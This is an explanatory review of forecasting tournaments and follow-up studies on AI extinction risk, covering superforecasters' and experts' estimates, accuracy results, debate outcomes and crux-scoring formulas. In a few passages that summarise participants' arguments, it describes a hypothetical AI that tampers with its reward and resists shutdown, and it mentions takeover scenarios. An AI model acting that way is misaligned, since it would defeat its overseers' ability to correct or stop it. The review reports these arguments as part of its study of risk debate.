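Dividing each group's extinction estimate in the table by its catastrophe estimate gives about 18% for superforecasters and 25% for AI experts. Ratios of medians are only a rough guide to what individuals believed, but these suggest that the groups had similar views on how likely an AI catastrophe was to kill nearly everyone, and disagreed mostly about whether there would be one at all.

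Superforecasters gave low estimates of AI risk but still thought that reducing it deserved resources. In surveys before and after the tournament, the organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to prevent different catastrophes. Both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. In the later survey, when superforecasters imagined dividing $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of these risks, they put nuclear war first. As in the Summit survey, people's views on where extra resources should go did not reliably indicate which risk they considered largest.

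### Disagreement within the groups

The individual forecasts, which the organisers published, vary far more within each group than the medians differ between the groups. Some superforecasters put the probability of AI extinction by 2100 at exactly zero, and the highest superforecaster estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest estimate above zero. Of the 29 AI experts, two gave estimates far below the rest. The other 27 were spread fairly evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between 0.1% and near certainty, so the highest of these estimates was almost a thousand times the lowest. The two groups' medians differed by a factor of eight.

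The general experts on existential risk agreed more closely, but their estimates still differed by a factor of ten to a hundred. Forecasts for 2030 varied most. The AI experts' highest estimate of the chance of extinction by that year was about ten billion times their lowest. The superforecasters' median for 2030 was 0.0001%, but one of them answered 21.9% in the first stage.

Some of this variation is less important than it looks. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million and someone who puts it at one in a trillion both think it almost certainly won't happen, and would probably support the same policies. People also have little practice at telling such small numbers apart. The spread among AI experts matters more, because the difference between expecting extinction and giving it a 0.1% chance affects almost any decision about AI.

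A few answers were probably careless. Participants later recalled teammates who had given an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is inconsistent if the later forecast also covers the years up to 2030. One forecaster apparently thought fewer than 100 more people would ever live.

The format of the questions may also have affected the numbers. In a survey of college graduates that the organisers ran alongside the tournament, the median estimate of the probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. When they answered in odds, after seeing examples of very unlikely events, the median was about a million times lower. Tournament participants had more experience with such questions, so the format probably affected them less, but nobody tested this.

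The experts also read background material that listed earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were 5%. This may have drawn their answers toward 5%. But the superforecasters read the same list, so it can explain the gap between the groups only if it influenced the experts more.

These differences within groups make it hard to explain the XPT as a dispute between two camps. Experts were more worried on average, but knowing that someone was an AI expert would not have helped you much in predicting whether they put the probability of extinction at 1% or 50%.

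### Did anyone change their mind?

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Estimates within teams also converged very little, although members could earn money by persuading others and by accurately predicting their views.

Karger and colleagues point out that this would be puzzling if participants were *Bayesian agents*, who revise their probabilities by exactly as much as new evidence warrants. Such agents would treat a well-informed opponent's disagreement as evidence. If a superforecaster at 0.38% met an AI expert at 3%, and each considered the other equally well informed and equally good at judging the evidence, they might both move to the geometric mean of their estimates, about 1.1%. The superforecaster's estimate would nearly triple and the expert's would fall by almost two thirds. The groups' actual forecasts moved much less than that.

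Participants may have thought their opponents less competent than themselves, and so seen little reason to change their estimates when they disagreed. McCluskey saw little evidence that either group knew much about AI risk that he didn't already know. A participant from the skeptical side thought that most of those who worried about AI had only a surface-level understanding of machine learning.

Karger and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people looked for evidence confirming what they already believed, and did so more freely where nobody would soon prove them wrong. They cite the finding that strong proponents of AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but ordinary ones for the next few years. This fits their explanation, but an unbiased person who expected dangerous AI to arrive around 2050 would make similar forecasts. Skeptics had the same incentive, since they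 could predict a safe century without risking embarrassment before 2100.

Forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so participants might have changed their minds later. The institute contacted a few of them again in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, and most kept their estimates. Some participants attributed the lack of change to the tournament's format, which they thought had left too little time for the arguments about AI. The institute's 2023 follow-up study tested this objection.

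### Timelines and short-run forecasts

Participants who disagreed about extinction often agreed about the near future. The organisers compared the people most and least concerned about AI on 45 shorter-run indicators and found surprisingly high agreement. The experts and superforecasters also gave similar forecasts for how well AI would do on three standard tests by 2030. The organisers concluded that the superforecasters' doubts about AI risk did not come mainly from expecting an "AI winter", a slowdown in technical progress.

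The groups differed more about when AI would reach a high level of general ability. In a Turing test, judges try to tell an AI system from a human. The median superforecaster expected a system to pass a demanding version of the test in 2060, while the median expert expected this in 2045. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed, and experts gave a 9% chance.

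A different definition of advanced AI could change the superforecasters' answers considerably:

| Event | Superforecasters' median forecast |
|---|---|
| "Advanced AI" exists | 50% by 2060 |
| Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 20% by 2050 |
| AI can cheaply replace all human labour, or transforms the world to a similar degree | 13% by 2070 |
| World output in one year is more than 15% above its previous peak | 3.75% by 2070 |

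The superforecasters apparently thought AI could become very capable without replacing human workers or greatly speeding up economic growth. That belief could substantially lower someone's risk estimate, and a question about when "AGI" will arrive might not reveal it.

The researcher Ajeya Cotra's model estimates when developers will be able to afford enough computation to train *transformative AI*, which the XPT organisers defined by the growth in world output in the last row of the table. The model gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070 when it uses the superforecasters' median forecasts for computing costs, spending and efficiency. Their direct forecast of that chance was roughly a tenth as high. Either they did not accept the model's other assumptions, or they did not connect their forecasts of these inputs with their forecast of transformative AI.

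The timing of the forecast risk also suggests that timelines account for some of the gap:

| AI causes extinction by | Superforecasters | AI experts | AI experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

Judging by these medians, AI experts placed more than a third of their estimated risk for the century before 2050, while superforecasters placed only about a twelfth of theirs there. Because the experts expected the danger sooner, the ratio of their estimate to the superforecasters' shrinks as the period gets longer. It stays above one, however, so timing alone cannot explain the difference.

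After the tournament, the organisers ran a more direct test, a survey that asked participants to estimate the chance of human extinction assuming that AGI or transformative AI had arrived by 2070. The unconditional figures in the table differ from those above because they cover only the 78 superforecasters and 21 to 23 AI experts who answered this survey.

| Forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
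|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction, assuming AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction, assuming transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% |

Assuming the same arrival date narrowed the gap between experts and superforecasters but did not close it, so differing timelines do not explain the whole gap. The experts' median estimate was about nine times the superforecasters' without any assumption, six times assuming AGI by 2070, and three times assuming transformative AI by 2070. Even when superforecasters assumed AGI by 2070, their median of 1% was below the 2% that experts gave without that assumption.

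The question's wording makes even this narrowing doubtful. During the tournament, the organisers asked about extinction *caused by AI*. In the later survey, they asked for the probability of human extinction given AGI, without specifying the cause. Anyone who took that literally would have included other causes, such as nuclear war and pandemics. The answers for AGI, 1% and 6%, are the same as the two groups' medians for extinction from any cause in the main tournament. Assuming AGI may therefore have barely changed people's estimates, which may have risen mainly because the question covered more causes. In that case, timelines explain even less of the gap than the table suggests.

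McCluskey gives timelines and capabilities more weight. He guesses that about half of the disagreement over whether AI would have a big impact this century came from disagreement about how powerful it would become. Many superforecasters he talked to suspected that recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. One of them found it mysterious how an AI system could understand cause and effect. McCluskey pointed him to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality, and the superforecaster came to think the problem might be solvable.

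### The arguments for high and low forecasts

The teams' rationales mostly discuss whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time and how it could kill so many people. On the first question, people with low estimates argued that existing methods would need one or more fundamental breakthroughs, and that AI researchers had a history of being too optimistic. Those with high estimates pointed to the rapid progress of the previous decade and to the language model GPT-3, which had acquired abilities that nobody had programmed into it, such as simple arithmetic.

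On the second question, the skeptics argued that killing all but 5,000 people would be extremely difficult. An AI system would have little reason to hunt down uncontacted tribes and the inhabitants of remote islands, since they would pose no threat to it. The armed forces of several nuclear powers would also resist. The other side replied that a superintelligent system could invent weapons nobody had thought of, and could also kill people unintentionally. For example, it might lower the level of oxygen in the atmosphere to prevent metal from corroding.

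The argument about remote tribes can explain why both groups thought extinction less likely than catastrophe. It probably explains little of the difference between the two groups, because a person could accept it completely and still put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 12%.

Several arguments were about an AI system's goals. Some forecasters saw no reason for a system to attack people when space contained far more resources than Earth. Others reasoned that a system trained to maximise a reward might find it easier to tamper with the reward than to earn it. If it did tamper, people would want to shut it down, so it would have a reason to stop them.

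In their rationales, forecasters also discussed several other questions, including whether misalignment would cause disaster. Those who thought this unlikely argued that safety research was attracting attention and would produce breakthroughs, or that developers could limit each system to narrow functions and have other AI systems check it. Those who were more worried thought safety research was falling behind. One cited a forecasting tournament in which participants had underestimated AI progress on most tests but overestimated it on the one most related to safety. The more worried forecasters also feared that companies would put profit first and that developers might get only a few attempts at aligning a powerful system.

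Forecasters also argued about whether people would give AI control over anything dangerous. Optimists expected governments to regulate AI and militaries to keep a human in charge of nuclear weapons. Pessimists expected people to hand over control for convenience, and thought militaries would want faster decisions about how to respond to a suspected attack.

These arguments give limited support to the view that people disagree about AI risk because they disagree about how hard alignment is. Alignment was clearly one reason for disagreement, but so were AI's future abilities, the ways it could kill people and the strength of human defences. The rationales do not show how much each reason affected anyone's forecast. The organisers also asked only for the total risk from AI, and the scenarios behind it included deliberate military use, engineered pathogens and accidental nuclear war as well as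 misaligned systems, so the forecasts cannot be used to rank these sources of risk.

### The 2025 accuracy study

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares forecasts with outcomes for the 38 of the 172 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. The questions' topics included AI progress, climate technology, and nuclear and biological weapons.

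Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did much better than the college graduates, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

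The typical participant was no more accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the existing trend. Many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and such rules tend to predict both well. Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was no evidence that the median was more accurate than extending the trend.

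Both groups had expected slower progress in AI. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcomes on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for secondary-school students. MATH consists of mathematics competition problems, MMLU covers dozens of academic and professional subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

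| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times the probability that superforecasters did. These outcomes are closely related, since faster progress in language models would raise all of them together. It is therefore safer to treat them as roughly a single observation, which favours the experts by a factor of perhaps three. If the outcomes were independent, the four ratios could be multiplied, and the factor would be about 65.

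These results are compatible with the finding that the groups had similar forecasts for AI tests, because two groups can expect nearly the same score and still differ about how likely a much higher one is. They can therefore agree on the most likely outcome but disagree about how fast AI might progress if their forecasts turned out to be wrong.

The experts' advantage did not extend to climate technology, where they again expected more change than superforecasters did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. If experts generally expect technology to advance faster than superforecasters do, they will be more accurate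 in fields that advance quickly and less accurate in others. The two groups' similar overall accuracy would then be weak evidence about which to trust on AI.

The institute also checked whether participants' short-run accuracy was correlated with their estimates of the various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The experts most worried about AI and those least worried had made very similar near-term predictions. The college graduates were the only group in which the more accurate forecasters tended to give lower risk estimates.

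Skill could still matter for judging long-run risk despite the correlation of zero, because a score based on 38 questions also reflects luck, which weakens any correlation. If all 169 participants were included, the 95% interval for the correlation would run from about −0.15 to 0.15. That rules out a strong correlation between these scores and risk estimates, but underlying skill could still be moderately correlated with risk estimates.

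Track records do not settle the dispute. Neither side in the XPT has a better record than the other, and nobody can yet check whether success over two or three years predicts success over eight decades. Forecasters with good records do not always give low estimates, either. Samotsvety, a small group known for its strong results in forecasting competitions, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming no other catastrophe came first. A takeover need not kill 10% of humanity, so this is not directly comparable with the superforecasters' 2.13%, but the difference is too large for the definitions to explain easily.

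More XPT questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%, so a yes would favour the experts by a factor of nine, while a no would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.09. Either result would mainly test beliefs about when AGI will arrive, and would provide much less evidence about whether AGI is likely to kill people. The two groups still disagreed about that when they assumed AGI would exist by 2070.

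## The 2023 adversarial collaboration and other tests of discussion

After the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ended with superforecasters and experts still far apart, the blogger Scott Alexander suggested that discussion had never been fairly tested. He thought many participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction from AI before, and that a couple of months was too short to absorb them while debating a dozen other questions. Rosenberg and colleagues cite this objection alongside similar ones. One participant recalled that team members wrote fewer comments and messages as the tournament went on. Other readers suspected that the experts were at fault because they had spent too much time with people who shared their outlook and too little with thoughtful skeptics.

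If either suspicion is right, longer and better discussion should bring the two sides closer. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an *adversarial collaboration*, a joint study by people who disagree. In such a study, each side must show that it can describe the other's view fairly, and both agree in advance on what evidence would change their views.

### Eight weeks of discussion

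The institute recruited 11 skeptics from the tournament, nine of them superforecasters and two domain experts. All had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and all had impressed the organisers or other participants with their reasoning and willingness to cooperate. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well, and the institute expected them to put the risk above 10%. To find them, it started with people recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and then searched more widely. Several of the concerned also had strong public records on short-run forecasts, so both groups included good forecasters.

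The skeptics prepared by reading Holden Karnofsky's essay series *The Most Important Century* and other material on AI risk that Open Philanthropy staff suggested. Most also attended three one-hour sessions where they could question experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and ARIA, a British government research agency.

Most of the debate took place on an online forum, where moderators opened threads on the main points of disagreement and stepped in a few times when the tone became combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a one-hour video call with someone from the other group, in which the two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Moderators from the institute ran about 35 of these calls.

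The institute asked for three to ten hours of work a week and paid for up to ten. The median skeptic worked 80 hours, the paid maximum over eight weeks, while the median concerned participant worked 31. Participants spent only three or four of those hours in live conversation with an opponent and the rest reading, writing and forecasting, including rounds of quick forecasts on possible cruxes.

This is a good answer to Alexander's objection as he stated it. The participants had one topic instead of dozens, and the skeptics spent the equivalent of two working weeks on it.

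### How far the forecasts moved

All 22 participants estimated the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, both at the start and at the end. Existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse that keeps world output or population tiny for at least a million years.

| Forecast | Skeptics, start | Skeptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
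| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, nearly all of it because the concerned group's median fell. The ratio between the medians fell from 250 to about 170. Both groups contributed about equally to that change, since the skeptics' median rose by a factor of 1.2 and the concerned group's fell by a factor of 1.25.

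The skeptics' half of this convergence is doubtful, however, because their forecasts don't suggest that they became more worried as a group. Five skeptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and another's rose only because the first one contained a typo. Their median rose, but their mean fell.

The concerned group moved more consistently. Six people lowered their forecasts and nobody raised theirs. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, all six would have moved in the same direction only about 3% of the time. The shift is probably not due to chance, though the participants read the same news and forum, so their decisions were not independent.

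Even so, the two groups' ranges never overlapped. At the end, the most worried skeptic gave 2% and the least worried member of the concerned group gave 2.4%.

### Why the concerned group moved

Three of the six people who lowered their forecasts cited how governments and the public were responding to AI. GPT-4 had just become available when the study began, and regulators were starting to react. One participant went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown or halt in AI research now looked more likely. Another went from 25% to 20% because relevant people were taking the risk more seriously than the participant had expected. The third went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation, which their original reasoning had mostly left out.

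Of the other three, one better understood how often other species died out after humans arose. Another moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that would not meet that definition. The last gave no reason.

The concerned group's mean fell by 4.6 points, or about 51 points in total across 11 people. The three who mentioned policy account for 38 of those points, and one person accounts for 30. Most of the fall therefore came from people who were reacting, at least in part, to events outside the study.

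The effect of these events is hard to separate from that of the discussion. The participant who went from 21% to 18% seems to have reacted less to a particular event than to a factor they had overlooked, which eight weeks of questions about society's response may have brought to mind. A comparison group that made the same two forecasts without discussion would have helped, but the study had none.

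The policy explanation also affects how to interpret the convergence. Forecasting AI risk requires forecasting how people will respond to it, so wider alarm about AI can be a reason to lower one's estimate. Some of the concerned participants moved toward the skeptics' estimates because more people had come to share their concern, and they may not have found the skeptics' arguments any more convincing.

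### Would a milder definition have closed the gap?

One participant moved probability to an AI takeover that fell outside the definition, so the groups might have been closer on a less extreme outcome. The institute also asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median answer was 32% among the concerned and 1% among the skeptics.

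The ratio between the groups' forecasts was therefore 32 on this question, compared with about 170 for existential catastrophe. Some of the skeptics' very low figures evidently reflect the difficulty of killing nearly everyone. But the gap in percentage points was larger on this question, at 31 instead of 20, so the groups disagreed about whether AI would kill most people as well as about whether anyone would survive.

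One skeptic thought governments should respond the same way whether the chance of losing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%. People who hold that view could agree with the concerned group about policy while disagreeing about the probability, so convergence in the forecasts is an incomplete measure of what discussion achieved.

A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study had a related complaint. Their estimates for extremely bad outcomes were similar to the concerned group's, but they put extinction at perhaps a fifth of that probability, so they found the focus on extinction confusing and possibly misleading.

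### Did the two sides understand each other?

People can talk for 80 hours without understanding each other's arguments. To check for this, the institute asked all participants at the end of the study for the three best arguments each side had made. Rosenberg and colleagues then compared each group's description of its own case with its opponents' description of it.

| Whose case | Themes that both groups listed | Themes that only its supporters listed |
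|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | Extinction would require many things to go wrong; killing everyone is hard; the case for risk is mostly theoretical; people can probably control dangerous AI | There is little evidence that AI will want to harm large numbers of people; 2100 is too soon |
| Concerned | Past frequencies are a poor guide to a new technology; AI progress is fast; instrumental convergence is likely; alignment is hard; developers have incentives to be careless | Survival would require many things to go right |

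The overlap is large, and some answers went beyond repeating what the other side had said. One concerned participant made a case for optimism based on gradual progress, in which many systems would have nearly the same abilities and those with a stake in the existing order might stop a dangerous one. A skeptic, writing from the concerned group's point of view, complained of the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness".

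The concerned group's summary of the skeptics omits whether AI will have harmful goals and how soon it will be dangerous. The omission could matter because Rosenberg and colleagues consider both important sources of the disagreement. But it is weak evidence that the concerned group failed to understand these arguments, since each person could name only three and some did mention delays in putting AI to use across the economy.

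The fourth theme in the skeptics' row also combines two different views. Several skeptics expected researchers to make progress on alignment, or expected testing and safeguards to be good enough. The concerned group's version of this theme was mainly that people would notice dangers early and deal with them, as they have with other technologies. The same distinction separates the invented B, who expects alignment to succeed, from C, who expects the world to survive if it fails. An opponent could summarise the skeptics' optimism well enough for this survey without noticing which of the two views a given skeptic held.

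Another argument for concern that the skeptics named is that people should be very careful with anything that might be extremely dangerous, even if the danger is unlikely. The concerned group used this argument much less. It is a good reason to take precautions but not to raise a probability estimate, so a skeptic can consider it one of the other side's best arguments, accept it completely, and still answer 0.1%.

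The lists would have been more convincing with an independent check, such as an *ideological Turing test*, in which people write the case for a view they reject and judges try to tell their versions from those of real supporters. Rosenberg and colleagues made the comparison themselves, and they did not ask participants during the project whether the other group understood them.

Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants what they thought of the other group in general. Seven of the 11 skeptics and six of the 11 concerned said they were satisfied or very satisfied with the other group, while one skeptic and three of the concerned were dissatisfied. Some commented that their opponents had misunderstood their arguments or had the facts wrong. The researchers accept that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach than the ability to summarise a view.

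### How much the study can show

Supporters of Alexander's objection could say that eight weeks was still too short. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger replies that he sees no evidence that people would have agreed after 1,000 hours. That is fair, but an eight-week study could hardly have produced such evidence. The objection would be easier to test if its supporters predicted how much people's views should change after a given amount of discussion. On the evidence so far, a large increase in the time spent on AI has not visibly increased agreement.

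The recruitment also made agreement less likely. Superforecasters who had been persuaded during the tournament to give a probability above 1% were ineligible to be skeptics, so the skeptics had already resisted four months of persuasion. The concerned participants were known for presenting the case for concern clearly, and some worked on AI safety for a living. People who put the risk at 3% or 5% might respond quite differently to the same discussions, but none of the skeptics among the 22 participants started in that range.

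The concerned participants came largely through Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism community. They may have read many of the same essays and discussed them with the same people. If so, their 11 opinions are less informative than 11 opinions formed independently, and a different group of concerned experts might have been easier or harder to persuade.

The skeptics studied the case for concern at length and questioned several of its proponents, but the concerned group had no comparable programme of skeptical reading. The study is therefore a better test of whether skeptics become worried when they learn more than of whether worried experts relax. It is evidence against the idea that skepticism comes mostly from ignorance of the arguments, at least for these 11 people. It provides less evidence on whether the experts were the ones who needed more exposure to the other side, as other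 readers suspect.

The institute noticed that skeptics spent longer on each question, met deadlines more often and answered emails more readily, and suggested that they may be more conscientious. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned participants might be more open to new experiences. Nobody measured either trait, but if personality affects how people judge unfamiliar dangers, more discussion would not remove its influence.

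The institute asks whether a smaller group who work especially well together would do better in future studies, particularly if they met in person, had more time and had help from researchers. Such a study would test the objection more rigorously, but a result from three or four hand-picked pairs would be even harder to generalise than one from 22 people.

The peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025), appeared in the December issue of *Risk Analysis*. Its subtitle refers to the "limits" of adversarial collaboration, while the original report mentioned both its potential and its pitfalls. Peer review checks the methods and reasoning, but it cannot make up for the small number of participants or the way the institute chose them.

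### One speaker and an audience

Opinions shifted much more in about an hour at Harvard in March 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on an evening about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book and is president of MIRI, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Soares and Kestin also wrote the paper.

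Attendees chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment. The researchers could match answers from before and after the event for 89 people. The mean, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose by about six percentage points to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people moved up, six moved down and 54 did not change.

| Familiarity with the topic | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean shift in points |
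|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

People with little or moderate familiarity made up about half of the 89 but produced roughly nine tenths of the net increase. Familiarity had no significant correlation with people's estimates before the event, so starting near the top of the scale does not explain why experts' estimates changed little. The less familiar people began with similar opinions but held them less firmly.

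The pattern is less certain for the experts. Even if they had been as likely to move up as the people who knew a great deal, there would have been about an 8% chance that none of the ten did. Two experts moved down, which could easily be chance. The familiarity ratings may also be biased, because attendees gave them only after the event, and someone who had just changed their mind might be more inclined to say they had known little beforehand.

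The setting may explain some of the overall rise. Everyone had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and they may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, although the poll was anonymous. Of the 129 people who completed the first survey, 40 did not complete the second, and those 40 may have been less impressed than the rest. The second survey came straight after the discussion, so it cannot show whether the new opinions lasted.

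Comparing this result with the 2023 study requires care because the two used very different scales. The lowest range at Harvard was "under 5%", which every skeptic in the 2023 study would have chosen both times. A skeptic who multiplied their estimate by a thousand would therefore have counted as unchanged. The concerned participant who went from 21% to 18% would have moved to a lower range, and measuring between the midpoints of the ranges would have given a change of 17.5 points instead of three.

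People answering the Harvard question also had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. New regulation, the main reason the concerned group gave for lowering its estimates in 2023, was therefore irrelevant to the answer.

### Persuasion and exchange

The two studies also tested different things. At Harvard, one person argued for a conclusion, and most of the listeners who changed their minds moved toward it. Kestin's questions made the event more balanced than a lecture, but nobody on stage defended a low estimate as their own view. An audience that heard an equally skilled skeptic might have moved the other way. The Harvard result shows that people with little background respond to a well-presented case, but it provides hardly any evidence about whether the case is correct.

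In an exchange, each side hears and can answer the other's best arguments. If both then move toward the same figure, it has withstood criticism from people who wanted to refute it. Forecasters would therefore have found convergence in the 2023 study very informative, and they were disappointed not to see it.

The audiences differed as much as the formats, so these results don't show that persuasion works and exchange does not. The Harvard audience included many newcomers, while the 2023 study had almost none. Within the Harvard audience, where everyone saw the same event, the people who knew most changed their estimates least. Familiarity with the subject therefore seems to explain at least part of the difference in results, because people who have already considered an argument have little reason to change their estimate when they hear it again.

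Researchers could separate the two explanations by randomly assigning newcomers to hear a worried speaker, a skeptical speaker or a debate between them, and asking for their estimates again some months later. If the first two groups moved in opposite directions and the third barely moved, the Harvard result would mainly reflect who was speaking. If all three groups ended up near the same estimate, the arguments themselves would explain more of the result.

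### Adversarial collaborations in other fields

The small movement in the 2023 study may also be normal for adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of 29 scholars from 13 projects. The researchers had approached the participants in 18 projects, mostly in psychology and economics. Philip Tetlock co-wrote both the survey and the 2023 study.

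Only ten people (34%) reported a shift in beliefs, and because the question covered either side, some of them may have meant their opponents' beliefs rather than their own. Those who reported a change said either that both sides had moved about equally or that the adversary had moved toward them. Five complained that the adversary had not moved enough. Nobody said that the results had favoured the other side more than their own.

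The true rate of persuasion could be even lower. The researchers contacted 87 people, and nobody who had started a collaboration without completing it replied. People whose theories did badly may also have been less willing to answer, which would help explain why none appear in the survey.

The 2023 study did better by a simple count, since 15 of its 22 participants changed their forecasts, even excluding the typo. Such a count means little, though, because a change from 0.10% to 0.12% counts as much as one from 60% to 30%, and a change away from the other side counts as much as one toward it.

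Most of the scholars thought the collaborative work was better than their usual research, and 27 of the 29 would collaborate this way again, though nine of those had reservations. Many had learned when each theory held and when it failed. An arbiter who had overseen several projects had never seen anyone change their mind entirely, but thought the results so far had not justified a complete change, since they tended to show that both sides had exaggerated.

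Unlike the participants in the AI study, those scholars could design an experiment together, agree on what each theory predicted and then collect the data. Nobody can run an experiment on whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The 22 participants could agree only on questions that would mostly be answered by 2030, so when the eight weeks ended, they had specified the evidence that might change their minds but had not yet seen it.

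## Which events by 2030 would change each group's mind

The skeptics and the concerned ended the 2023 study almost as far apart as they began. They and the organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, or things that might change participants' minds, and Rosenberg and colleagues turned the most promising into 37 forecasting questions. All but one of these concern events by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of the other four.

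For each question, participants estimated the probability that the event would happen and the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 if it did. The researchers then calculated each participant's implied probability of catastrophe if the event did not happen, using the fact that the weighted average of the two conditional probabilities must equal the participant's original estimate.

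### How to score a crux

A question is a poor crux if its answer would not change anyone's estimate, or if the only answer that would do so is very unlikely. The *value of information* (VOI) takes account of both. It measures how much a person expects to learn about the catastrophe from the answer. If U is the catastrophe and C is the event in question:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

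D(p, q) = p × log(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a new probability p is from an old one q and is zero when the two are equal. The study's figures correspond to base-10 logarithms.

The most informative possible question is whether the catastrophe itself will happen, because the answer would remove all of a person's uncertainty about it. The VOI of that question is the entropy of the person's probability estimate q, which is −q × log q − (1 − q) × log(1 − q). Any other question's *percent of maximum* is its VOI divided by this entropy.

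Rosenberg and colleagues give two examples, one of which appeared in the first section. The last four rows apply the formulas to their numbers.

| | Concerned participant | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 25% | 1% |
| Chance that the event happens | 20% | 20% |
| Estimate if it happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Estimate if it does not | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Average of the two, weighted by their chances | 25.0% | 1.0% |
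| VOI | 0.0127 | 0.0023 |
| Highest possible VOI | 0.244 | 0.0243 |
| Percent of maximum | 5.2% | 9.5% |

The concerned participant expects to change their estimate by about 7.5 percentage points, and the skeptic by less than one. But the skeptic starts with much less uncertainty, so the answer removes a larger share of it.

Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. But VOI alone is still higher for the second change, because D is about nine times as large. The order reverses only when each person's VOI is divided by that person's maximum, so percent of maximum is the better scale for comparing the two groups.

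The examples represent a typical participant's own best question, which had a median score of 5.29% of the maximum among the concerned and 9.53% among the skeptics. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because choosing the best of 37 rough scores tends to favor scores that are high by chance.

### Measuring whether two people would agree more

The *value of discrimination* (VOD) measures how much the answer to a question would narrow the gap between two people. It compares their disagreement now with their average disagreement once they know the answer:

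VOD = J now − [P(C) × J if C happens + P(not C) × J if it does not]

Here J is D(a, b) + D(b, a), where a and b are the two people's estimates of the probability of the catastrophe. They usually also disagree about P(C), so the formula combines their estimates of it by taking the geometric mean of their odds. If one gives event C a 99% chance and the other 1%, the combined probability is 50%.

A positive VOD means the two would disagree less on average after learning the answer, and a negative one means they would disagree more. In an example from the study, Alice is nearly certain that AGI is coming and puts the risk of catastrophe at 60%. Bob thinks AGI is very unlikely and puts the risk at 1%, but would raise that to 60% if it arrived. Their disagreement, now 1.28, would fall to zero if AGI arrived and rise to about 1.5 if it did not. The VOD is about 0.52, or 40% of their present disagreement.

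No question in the study did nearly as well for the typical pair.

### The strongest shared crux

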